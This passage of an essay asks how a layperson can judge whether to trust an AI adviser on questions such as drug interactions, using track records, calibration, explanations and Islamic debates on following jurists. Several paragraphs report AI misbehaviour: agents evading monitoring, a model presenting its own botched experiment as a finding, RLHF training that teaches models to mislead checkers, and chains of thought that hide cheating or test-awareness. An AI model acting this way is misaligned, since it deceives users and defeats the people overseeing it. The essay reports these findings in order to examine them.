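Suppose the patient thinks there is a 30% chance that the certifier is a sham and approves 90% of all apps, good or bad. From her point of view, an unreliable app then has a 41% chance of approval (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 90%). Her doubt about the certifier lowers her confidence in an approved app by 13 percentage points, to 69%, which is still higher than the 50% she started with. If she were certain that the certifier was a sham, her confidence would stay at 50%. So the regress makes the approval uninformative only if she has no reason to think that the certifier can tell good apps from bad.

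### Popularity and fluency

Passing the Sunni theorists' test is much weaker evidence that an AI system is qualified than that a mufti is. AI systems seem to pass most of the test, since they answer anyone who asks, more than a billion people consult them, and many of those people act on what they read. But other jurists could hear a mufti's fatwas and object to them, while an AI system's answer to the patient appears only on her screen, where nobody who could spot an error is likely to see it.

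Al-Juwayni's objection also applies, because users mostly cannot judge the answers they accept. They will notice if a system gets a train time wrong, so its popularity is some evidence that it is good with train times. A person who combines two medicines on a system's advice and feels fine has learned much less about whether the advice was good, because a combination that harms one user in 500 leaves the other 499 feeling fine. Many people also use a system because it is free or came with their phone. Their numbers reflect the company's pricing and its deals with phone makers, whereas Fadel's argument depends on each person having watched the adviser and formed their own opinion.

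Fluency is an even worse guide. A person's ease in speaking about a technical subject is some evidence that she has spent years on it, but Goldman considers it weak evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have also learned to give quick, smooth replies. He cites Brewer's warning that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it. Clark adds that judging experts by how well they argue favours smooth talkers over people who speak with an accent or in a second language. An AI system's fluency is not even weak evidence of knowledge, because a language model can write equally polished prose about subjects it handles well and subjects it handles badly.

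### Who examines AI systems

The patient would do better to rely on something like Sistani's two witnesses, meaning people who can judge the system and have examined it. Developers, independent evaluators, government institutes and medical regulators all examine AI systems, but they have different access to the systems and look for different things.

The developer has the most access to the model, since it can test unreleased versions and knows how it trained them. Companies often publish their results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. But a company that publishes one is vouching for itself, as in al-Juwayni's method, though with more documentation. Many of the tests also measure how dangerous the model is. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.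 A model that could help with such a weapon presumably knows a good deal of chemistry, but it may not know which cold remedies are safe with the patient's daily medicine.

Independent evaluators have no product to defend, but what they can find depends on the access that companies give them. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published by the evaluation group METR in October 2026, describes a three-week test of the system that OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents. Two researchers, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, had deep access to the system and found several ways in which an agent could avoid it. Nobody could have discovered these through the public chat window. But the patient can't infer anything about drug interactions from this finding, because it concerns how well a company supervises its AI agents. Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's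 work came closer to Sistani's two witnesses, since the testers knew the work, but its result applies only to work of that kind.

Government institutes tend to concentrate on threats to public safety. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had tested them with their safeguards off, which is the right way to find out what a model could do in the worst case. But the public uses a different version from the one it tested.

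Medical regulators come closest to what the patient needs, because they check whether a product works for a stated purpose. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Clairity Breast, software that estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next five years from a routine mammogram. The agency relies heavily on evidence the maker submits, so it sees less than the maker does, but it can keep a product off the market. Its weakness for patients is that it examines few of the systems people consult. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for diagnosis or treatment will usually fall outside the process.

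So the patient will have trouble finding even one competent witness who has tested her chatbot on drug interactions. If a pharmacists' association asked a named version of the chatbot a few thousand questions about them and published the results, those results would help her more than all the reports above.

### Fields, models and products

A human expert's credentials belong to a field, and courts enforce the limits of that field. Dillon cites a 2014 case in which a US appeals court held that a blood specialist was not qualified to testify about a spinal cord disorder. In a 2009 case, a man with experience of road cycling was not qualified to say how organisers should run a mountain bike race. A general AI model has no declared field. It will answer questions about medicines, tax and usury in the same confident prose, so the user cannot tell when a question is outside its competence.

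A blanket notice that the answers are not medical advice doesn't solve this, because it covers both the health questions the system handles well and those it handles badly. A useful declaration would be narrower. For example, a company might state that pharmacists have checked its system's answers on the 300 most common medicines for adults with healthy kidneys. A patient with kidney disease would then know that the check doesn't cover her.

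The patient also uses a product built around a model, rather than the model alone. Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an app on a model that evaluators have tested thoroughly. The chain instructs the model to keep its answers short, connects it to a list of drugs, and switches to a cheaper model at busy times. Short answers may leave out a warning, while a good drug list may make the app more reliable than the model alone. The evaluators' report on the model covers none of these changes.

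Clark finds a similar problem with teams of scientists. One paper from the Large Hadron Collider lists 2,926 authors, too many for a layperson to check. Checking each of them would not be enough, because how well a group works depends partly on how its members work together. The membership may also change during a long project. Clark recommends assessing both the individuals and the group. For the pharmacy app, that means asking who tested the model and who tested the finished app.

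In *Islamic Laws*, Sistani distinguishes the jurist from the channel through which his rulings reach people. A follower who has found his jurist may hear a ruling from the jurist himself, from two upright people who report it, or from someone whose word he trusts. He may also read it in the jurist's manual if he is confident that the manual is correct. A jurist's expertise doesn't help a follower whose manual misstates his rulings. But the follower may act on the manual until he is certain that a ruling has changed, and he doesn't have to investigate if he merely suspects it.

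That leniency suits a setting in which an honest mistake does not count against the follower, but it suits a patient less well, because a company can replace the model behind an app overnight and keep the same name and icon. The FDA generally requires a new review when a maker changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, unless the agency has authorised the planned change in advance. Most chatbots are not subject to such a rule. A patient who relies on an evaluation should therefore check that it covers the product and version on her phone. If she can't find out, she should treat the evaluation as evidence about a similar product.

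## Judging an adviser by its record

A patient who can't find anyone competent to vouch for her chatbot can still ask how often it has been right before. Goldman suspected that past records were a novice's best evidence, but saw the obvious objection that novices can't score an expert's old answers because they don't know the right ones.

He replies that a novice who cannot answer a question now may easily answer it later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone outdoors there will know. So someone who knows no astronomy can check an astronomer's old prediction. If the astronomer makes many such predictions and they keep coming true, the novice can conclude that he has some source of knowledge she lacks, even if she never learns what it is.

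The car owner judges her mechanic in the same way when she sees that his repairs work, and a patient can judge a doctor by whether the treatments work. Goldman adds that the patient or machine should recover faster than untreated ones, since most colds clear up whatever the doctor prescribes. He also points out that a doctor is often unlikely to find the right treatment by luck, because she has tens of thousands of medicines to choose from.

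The question about the two medicines is much easier to guess because the answer is yes or no. If 95% of the pairs people ask about are safe together, a system that always answered yes would be right 95% of the time without any knowledge of pharmacology. The patient needs to know how often the system answers yes when the pair is dangerous, which an overall accuracy score may not show.

### Why jurists looked at learning instead

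Islamic jurists could make little use of records, because no later event shows that a ruling was right. If a jurist rules that one wash purifies a vessel, nothing that later happens to the vessel can prove him wrong. Other jurists may find a flaw in his reasoning, but a layperson who relies on their criticism is relying on expert testimony again. So the tests in *Following a Jurist (Taqlīd)*, the opening chapter of Sistani's handbook, concern a jurist's learning and uprightness. If a follower cannot establish which of two jurists is more learned, he should prefer the one who researches more thoroughly and takes more care in giving rulings. The follower is then using a record of a kind, but only of how each jurist works.

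People in a small town can see whether a doctor's patients recover, so the sick have a way to find out which doctors are knowledgeable. The muqallid has no such way to judge jurists, a difference that is easy to miss when jurists use their favourite comparison, the physician.

Events will show whether an AI system was right about a train time or next month's inflation figure, but not whether it was right that a loan is usurious. Drug interactions fall in between, because the harm is visible but may be rare. One patient's experience reveals little, so someone has to collect the results of many.

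### When everyone follows the best record

Huang writes in *Track Records* that laypeople seldom have access to what an expert believed in the past, and usually couldn't judge those beliefs if they did. Access is less of a problem with AI, since testers can put thousands of questions to a system and keep all its answers. But Huang argues that records can mislead even when everyone can see them and every score is correct.

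The argument rests on a computer model in which a community of scientists tries to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. They consider six possible answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. In each round every scientist tosses the coin once and revises her opinion, some with more random error than others. Her opinion implies a forecast for the next toss, which earns a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. In Huang's version the score is

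1 − (forecast − result)²,

where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. A forecast of 30% heads scores 0.51 if the coin lands heads and 0.91 if it lands tails. A scientist's track record is her average score so far, and everyone can see it.

Huang compares two versions of this community. In one, scientists use only their own tosses. In the other, most of them also move their opinions towards the average opinion of the colleagues with the best records, with some consulting only the top 5% and others as many as half the community. The community that consulted was less accurate than the one that did not, even though one would expect the weaker scientists to gain from consulting. The most consulted scientists were also much less likely to be the accurate ones.

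Early luck explains much of this. After a few tosses, some scientists have good records only by luck, and their errors spread as others copy them. Later records do little to reveal who was lucky, because by then everyone's opinions are so close that their forecasts score almost the same. In Huang's example, a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and two scientists put the figure at 70% and 72%. The first scientist's average advantage is 0.0004 a toss. It would take about 8,400 tosses for that advantage to be twice its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation.

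Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until round 51 to consult anyone, and less when half of them chose their informants at random. Huang doubts that either remedy is practical, because data are often expensive and each scientist has a reason to consult the best performers. A similar model by Bruner and Holman gave better results, partly because its scientists were much slower to learn whom to trust.

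Huang's scientists all gather their own evidence, and the harm comes from how they influence each other. A patient who looks up a chatbot's record and follows its advice doesn't change the chatbot, so she doesn't cause this problem. But she may still suffer from it if she relies on the experts' favourite, as the previous section suggested she might. She should then ask whether that favourite became popular because of a few early successes.

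### How long a record has to be

Suppose pharmacists check 50 of a system's answers about drug interactions and find no errors. Statisticians would put the 95% upper bound on its error rate at 5.8%, because a system that was wrong that often would still answer 50 independent questions without an error about one time in twenty (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05). The true rate may be far lower, but 50 correct answers are not enough to show that.

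For a clean record of *n* answers, the bound is the error rate *p* at which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

If an adviser has made no errors in *n* answers, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so 300 answers without an error give a bound of about 1%. A single error raises the bound considerably when the record is short. With 50 answers, one mistake raises it from 5.8% to about 9.1%.

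The woman selling her flat could reasonably skip the tax adviser if the chance of an error was below about 0.6%. She would need a clean record of nearly 500 answers to questions like hers to get the upper bound on that chance so low. Few people will ever collect that many themselves. A user who has checked 20 answers from a chatbot and found them all good can only rule out an error rate much above 14%.

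These figures hold only if the checked answers are independent and the testers drew the questions from the kind the user will ask. Fifty differently worded questions about the same painkiller are closer to one test than to fifty.

### Easy and hard questions

Huang mentions that a top scientist who takes on only extremely hard questions may have a worse record than a less able colleague. The same can happen with AI systems and the people they compete with.

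Suppose a system is right on 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and nine in ten of the questions in a test are easy. Its overall score is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%.

A patient who reads this figure will expect the system to be wrong about 6% of the time, but if her question is hard, the chance of an error is 40%.

A hospital pharmacist might be right on 99% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones. Her colleagues answer most of the easy questions themselves, so nine in ten of the questions that reach her are hard. Her overall score is 81.9%, 12 points lower than the system's, even though she is better on both kinds of question.

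Testers can avoid this by giving the system and the pharmacist the same questions, or by reporting easy and hard questions separately. The patient then has to work out whether her question is easy or hard. She may have some idea, for instance if she takes six other medicines or has kidney disease, but a layperson often can't tell. It would help her if the system expressed less confidence when it was more likely to be wrong.

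### Calibration

Calibration is how closely an adviser's stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. If an adviser is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. To measure this, testers ask the adviser many questions with known answers and record its answers and its confidence in each. They then group the answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were correct.

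Suppose a system gives 200 answers with 95% confidence and 170 of them are right, which is 85%. It gives another 100 with 70% confidence, and 68 are right. It is overconfident by 10 points in the first group and by 2 in the second. Weighting the gaps by the number of answers gives

(200 × 10 + 100 × 2) / 300 = 7.3 points.

This weighted average is called the expected calibration error, and a perfectly calibrated system would score 0.

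Good calibration is not enough. The system that scored 94.2% could attach "94.2% sure" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated on that test, but this would not help a patient with a hard question. If it was right on 98% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, and gave those figures instead, it would be equally well calibrated and much more useful. Its Brier score would also be higher, at about 0.958 rather than 0.945, when calculated as one minus the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

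The training that turns a language model into an assistant can damage its calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model before and after this training on a large multiple-choice test. Before the training, the probabilities the model gave its answers differed from how often they were correct by about 1 percentage point on average. Afterward, the average gap was about 7 points. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that the version people use may be less well calibrated than the earlier one.

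Users may also misread how confident a model is. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers and explanations from models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' own confidence. So a model may have useful information about its own reliability that the user never gets, because its answer sounds equally sure whether its internal probability was 60% or 98%.

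### Forecasting records

Forecasting contests produce the sort of record Goldman had in mind, because contestants submit their forecasts before anyone knows the answers, which can be looked up later. The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular tournaments for AI bots and compares the bots with professional forecasters. In its spring 2026 tournament, from 7 January to 15 April, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions.

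A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points a question in that tournament. Metaculus's 95% interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots, so the result doesn't settle which team was better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points in the summer round. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20.03 points, far more than chance could easily explain.

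A user can't assume that this record applies to whichever bot she uses. The near-tie was between two teams, so that comparison did not test the forecasts of a single ordinary chatbot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points a question, and when Wilson ranked bots and professionals individually, professionals took the top four places.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another contest. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems have not matched them in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer. But it rightly points out that Metaculus questions all resolve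 fairly soon. A good record of forecasting what will happen by August is weaker evidence of accuracy about what will happen in ten years, and nobody can collect a long record of ten-year forecasts quickly.

### Records on ordinary work

Most requests to AI are not for forecasts, and Epoch AI has tested models on more ordinary tasks from its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders used a list of the things a good employee's work would have to get right (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the items on average.

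Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failed task, not as 65% of the work done, because someone would still have to find and fix every mistake. They also suspect that the models earned many of their points on the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do. A layperson reading its report would have seen a clear result and had no reason to suspect the setup.

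The average makes the models look worse because it leaves out some work that the best models could already do. Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models that lead Epoch's general index of benchmark results were among the six that fell short of its employee standard in November. An employer who looked only at the index would not have learned this. Similarly, a model's high place on the index does not show a patient that it is good on drug interactions.

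### Tests that mislead

A high test score is evidence of a system's ability only if the system had to work out the answers. AI models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include a test's questions and answers, a problem called leakage. Developers can also train a model towards a particular test without giving it the answers, which Hong and colleagues compare to coaching a pupil for a college entrance exam.

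Forecasts of future events avoid leakage, but testers have to wait for the events. Some save time by asking about past events and giving the model only documents from before they happened. The forecasting company FutureSearch checked one such test by reading a sample of Claude Opus 5's searches, and found none that suggested the model already had the answers. But FutureSearch could not rule out that training on more recent text than some rivals had made Opus 5 better at finding relevant news, even if that text did not include the outcomes.

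Another remedy is to use new questions. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best model scored 6 out of 10 in June 2026 on First Proof, a mathematics test whose problems had not appeared before. That score was soon out of date, as OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture four months later. Questions also stop being new once the testers publish them.

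Many published tests have other faults. Epoch AI reviewed a batch of benchmarks in October 2026, approving one, finding three flawed, and reaching no verdict on four more because they provided too little information (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A layperson can't tell from a table of scores which of the tests would pass such a review, so she needs experts to assess the record as well as the adviser.

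The most common problem with judging an AI by its test results is probably that the test differs from the user's situation. A medical exam question includes the facts needed to answer it, but a patient may not think to mention that she takes a herbal remedy. A system that does well on the exam may do badly with her if it doesn't ask. Models also sometimes identify a prompt as a likely test, and if they then behave differently, their test results are a poor guide to how they treat ordinary users.

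### When the adviser changes

A jurist can change his mind, and his followers may not hear about it. Sistani lets them rely on the printed manual in the meantime, and he is just as lenient towards people who pass rulings on. According to *Following a Jurist (Taqlīd)*, a man who has told a friend about a ruling need not tell him if the jurist later changes it. But if the man finds that he reported the ruling wrongly, and the mistake would make his friend act against his legal duty, he must correct it if he can.

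This distinction between a changed ruling and a misreported one helps little with medicines. Suppose a chatbot told the patient in March that she could combine her two medicines, and after an update in April it would tell her not to. Either the evidence has changed or one of the answers was wrong. She would want to know in both cases, because she may still be taking both, but she will find out only if she asks again.

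Under Sistani's rule about dead jurists, a follower goes to whichever jurist is more learned, dead or living. This suggests she might choose between versions in the same way, giving no weight to which is newer. A dead jurist also has the advantage that his rulings no longer change, so what scholars have established about his work remains true.

An old model would have the same advantage if people could go on using it. But the company usually replaces it, so the 300 error-free answers that pharmacists collected came from a version no longer in use. The new version will often be better overall, as the bots' improvement at Metaculus suggests, but it may still be worse at drug interactions. The old record is still some evidence about the new version, since the developer probably kept much of what worked, but it no longer supports an upper bound of 1% on its error rate.

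The pharmacists could test the new version on the same 300 questions. But if they had published the questions, the developer might have trained the new model on them, so they should keep some unpublished or write new ones. They would also need to know which model was answering. The software company Zapier ranks models on office tasks, and one entry in its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* is for Claude Fable 5.1 with a second model, Opus 5, completing some of the steps. Zapier discloses this, so readers can see that the score belongs to the pair. If a chatbot passed some questions to a second model without disclosing it, users could not tell which model's record applied to the answer they received.

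Businesses that build on a model can often choose a particular version and keep it until the developer withdraws it. A pharmacy chain could therefore stay with the version its pharmacists had tested, and test the next one before switching. A patient who opens a chatbot on her phone usually gets whichever version the company is running that day.

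## Judging an adviser by its explanations

A patient who can't find a test of her phone's chatbot can still read the reasons it gives, such as its explanation of how the liver breaks down her two medicines. Goldman distinguishes two ways a novice can learn from an expert's argument.

In direct argumentative justification, the novice has good reason to believe the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. Suppose a tenant who earns $3,900 a month asks an AI system whether a rent of $1,200 is less than a third of her income. It says yes, because a third of $3,900 is $1,300. She can check this in her head, so she no longer has to trust the system. The patient can't check the sentences about the liver this way, and she doesn't know what objections a pharmacist might raise.

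In indirect argumentative justification, the novice judges experts by how they argue. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert has an answer to all her rival's evidence, while the rival can't answer any of hers. The novice can't tell whether the answers are good, but greater knowledge would explain why only one expert has answers, so the novice has some reason to trust that expert more.

Goldman does not count debating skill alone as a sign of expertise, but a novice may mistake it for one. She learns less from a speaker's performance in a debate the more easily someone without the knowledge could have matched it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker knows the subject, and that a speaker who knows it would answer every objection in 90% of debates. If an ignorant speaker would do so in 30% of debates, a full set of answers raises her confidence to 75%. If a well-coached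 ignorant speaker would do so in 85% of debates, her confidence rises only to 51%.

A language model resembles the well-coached speaker because it will answer almost any objection, whether or not its answer is good. Researchers who study debate between AI systems as a way to supervise them hope that an equally able opponent will expose the bad answers, but the patient is consulting only one system.

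### Levy's objection

Levy (2024) thinks, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, that winning arguments is almost useless as a test of expertise in the disputes where people most need one. Both sides of the public argument about climate change have smooth speakers with a reply to everything. He expects a well-prepared debater to always outshine an expert who isn't also a skilled debater.

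Levy makes a similar complaint about the rest of Goldman's list. A novice would need to know how the field works to judge whether experts agree for good reasons, or whether their funding has biased them. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert passes judgement on a field outside her own, and they treat such judgements as unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who decides between rival experts is doing much the same thing with even less knowledge.

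Levy accepts that people often gain knowledge by using Goldman's signs of reliability, but he thinks the signs only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts a disreputable institute will trust its fellows, just as someone who trusts a university will trust its professors. Checking credentials more carefully won't help the person who trusts the institute. Levy's advice to novices is to "trust well", which he admits may not be very useful. He would rather change their surroundings so that the signs they see match actual reliability. He cites the history of trade, in which governments and trade associations developed other ways to vouch for goods as towns grew and buyers no longer knew the sellers.

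Levy's argument is most convincing for long public disputes in which one side is trying to look expert. The patient's cold remedy is not the subject of such a dispute, and Levy allows that a record of repairs can help someone choose between two mechanics. But his point about smooth argument still applies to her, because an AI system can write a polished case for a wrong answer without anyone intending to deceive her. If he is right, a published test of the system by pharmacists would help her more than learning to read explanations more critically.

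Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) point out in *Non experts* that some novices are also better than others at judging arguments. They draw on a review by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who found that people compare a message with what they already believe and more readily accept it if it fits. This comparison protects a reader who knows something about the subject, but a patient with no beliefs about liver enzymes has nothing to compare the explanation with.

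### Ibn Qayyim's demand for proof

Jurists who require laypeople to choose carefully, as Sistani does, usually ask them to compare scholars, not proofs. The fourteenth-century jurist Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya thought Muslims should follow evidence instead. *Al-Din al-Qayyim* (al-Kiranawi 2011), written in India in the 1930s, quotes his arguments and answers them one by one.

Defenders of taqlid relied on the verse that tells people to "ask the people of remembrance". Ibn Qayyim took "remembrance" to mean the Qur'an and the hadiths, the reports about the Prophet. On this reading, a layperson should ask scholars what the texts contain and then follow the texts, rather than adopt the scholars' opinions. Ibn Qayyim also argued that people who follow the great jurists without proof are not really following them, because the jurists themselves followed proof. He thought the material was manageable,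 with about 500 hadiths containing the fundamental laws and about 4,000 containing the details.

He made an exception for a person who has done his best and still can't find the answer. That person may follow someone more learned, just as a blind man relies on others for the direction of prayer. Al-Kiranawi replies that this exception covers everyone he wants to defend, since people practise taqlid because they can't work out the law themselves.

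His main reply is that showing a layman a proof does not end the layman's reliance on others. Suppose a critic tells the layman that a ruling by Abu Hanifa, the founder of another of the four Sunni schools, contradicts an authentic hadith. Asked how he knows it is authentic, the critic says that Ibn Hajar, a famous hadith scholar, accepted it. The layman would then be relying on Ibn Hajar instead of Abu Hanifa. Even if Ibn Hajar was right, a trustworthy narrator may have made a mistake, the hadith may mean something else, or a later text may have cancelled it. The layman can't settle any of this, so he has to take the critic's word.

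Al-Kiranawi also turns al-Shafi'i's image of the man gathering firewood at night against Ibn Qayyim. In his version, the man who picks up the snake is the layman who assesses proofs for himself and mistakes something else for a proof.

Al-Kiranawi is right that the layman still depends on other people. But a proof gives those people something to check. If the critic names the hadith, the layman can ask another scholar to look up whether Ibn Hajar accepted it. Likewise, if the patient can't assess the chatbot's explanation, she can show it to her pharmacist, who may see at once that a sentence about the liver is false.

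### Experiments with explanations and sources

Researchers can test whether explanations help by showing people right and wrong answers from an AI system and counting how many of each they accept. A useful explanation makes people accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from an AI system that was wrong half the time. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67% to 78%, and of wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Adding source links instead of an explanation raised acceptance of right answers to 73% and cut acceptance of wrong answers to 68%. People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

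When given both an explanation and sources, people accepted 80% of the right answers and 77% of the wrong ones. If they reacted the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, they would end up with the right answer about 74% of the time. Accepting every answer would make them right 90% of the time, so a layperson with a good adviser can do worse by trying to spot its errors from its explanations.

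The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the system was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened a source may have been more careful anyway. The researchers had supplied real and mostly accurate sources, which an AI system may not do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they support the answer poorly.

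Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested a situation closer to the patient's. They showed high school graduates answers to Indian engineering entrance exam questions that few of them could solve. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly identified as right or wrong. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's full working, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

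| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full working | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that people who saw all of the model's working accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. They judged correctly 60.4% of the time, exactly as often as people who saw arguments for and against. These results are more favourable to the working than the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the working merely persuaded them.

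The experiment is also too small to rank the explanations. The 25 people in each group together made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. With so few judgements, a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could plausibly be due to chance, and the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is only about 7.

People's ratings of whether an explanation helped were a poor guide to whether they had judged the answer correctly. When they rated the full working as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct.

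Explanations did better in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared four kinds of support and found that people with explanations accepted the AI's right answers most often (89.2%) and corrected its wrong ones most often (47.5%), though they still left more than half of the errors uncorrected. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found the opposite when people checked AI answers against a document. Those who also had an AI explanation relied on the system more and missed more of its errors than those who had only the document.

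Goldman's distinction may explain part of this disagreement. An LSAT question usually contains all the information needed to answer it, so a careful reader can follow the explanation and see where it goes wrong. This direct justification needs no special knowledge. Something similar happened in Kim and colleagues' experiment when an explanation contradicted itself. One wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictions like this, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. The patient can also catch a contradiction, but a false explanation of how her liver works may not contain one.

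### Training for approval

Two results from 2024 had already shown that explanations can mislead. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reported an experiment with 1,192 people, who found deceptive AI explanations more persuasive than honest ones. The deception there was deliberate, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that ordinary training could have a similar effect. Developers often train a model by rewarding the kinds of answers that people rate highly. After such training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people with a few minutes to check each answer mistook wrong answers for right ones more often. The rate rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming tasks.

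Developers have since made more use of problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1 model largely by rewarding correct final answers in subjects such as mathematics, so a persuasive wrong answer got no reward. This method removes the reward for misleading answers only where a program can check them. Programs cannot check most of the advice that laypeople ask for, and R1's training also included a stage based on human preferences.

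### Whether the displayed reasoning is the real reasoning

Many current models write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If these steps showed how the model reached its answer, an expert could look for where it went wrong. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, the chain of thought left out something that had changed the model's answer.

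Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Training can also make a chain of thought less revealing. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, penalised a model when its chain of thought showed it planned to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its chain of thought.

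*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that displayed reasoning encourages people to defer for bad reasons. Because the steps resemble human thought, the system seems capable of judgement. People who also believe that machines are objective, or cleverer than themselves, then let its judgement replace their own. The paper contains no new experiment, but it cites one in which some participants, shown an AI explanation that contradicted known medical facts, concluded that "the model must know something I don't". It also notes that users often see only a summary of the chain of thought, sometimes written by a smaller model.

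Lack and colleagues want to discourage people from asking AI systems for reasons. They compare AI systems to drugs, which doctors prescribe because trials show that they work, often without knowing exactly how. The comparison is a good argument for testing AI systems, and a patient with a good test of her chatbot would have little need for its reasons, but most users have no such test. The people who noticed that the figures for Brazil didn't add up could do so only because the system had given its reasons, whether or not those reasons had produced the answer.

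### What an explanation can give a layperson

An explanation is therefore most useful to a layperson if it contains something that she, or someone she can ask, is able to check.

A source is the obvious example, provided that the patient opens it. Lack and colleagues cite a study of Google's AI summaries in which fewer than 1% of searchers clicked through to a source. She should also look for the original wording. Al-Kiranawi observed that narrators of hadiths often passed on what they had understood rather than the exact words, so their own judgement entered the report. An AI system's summary of a drug leaflet has the same weakness. If the system quotes the sentence it relies on, she can look for it in the leaflet that came with her medicine.

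Stated uncertainty helps the patient in a different way, because she can use it to decide when to look further. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites two recent laboratory studies, one in which signs of uncertainty reduced overreliance and one in which highlighting the system's confidence helped people catch errors. Even with a well-calibrated figure of 90%, she can't tell whether her answer is among the 10% that are wrong, but she can decide that a 10% risk is too high for a tablet she doesn't need, and ask her pharmacist.

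An explanation can also include the conditions under which the answer would change. Suppose the patient's daily medicine is for high blood pressure. The system might tell her that she can take the cold remedy unless it contains a decongestant, which could raise her blood pressure. She can't judge the claim about decongestants, but she can read the ingredients on the packet. Goldman calls statements like the one on the packet exoteric, meaning that they are outside the expert's field and a novice may be able to check them. She still has to trust that the system is right about decongestants and hasn't left out another condition, but her pharmacist can confirm such a short rule in a few seconds. If the system adds that its answer assumes she takes nothing else, she may also remember a herbal remedy she hadn't thought to mention.

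## Judging whether the adviser is honest and free of conflicting interests

A pharmacist who knows which cold remedy is right for a patient may still have a reason to recommend a different one, for instance if it is her shop's own brand. Her training shows that she is able to give the patient good advice, but it doesn't show that she will do so.

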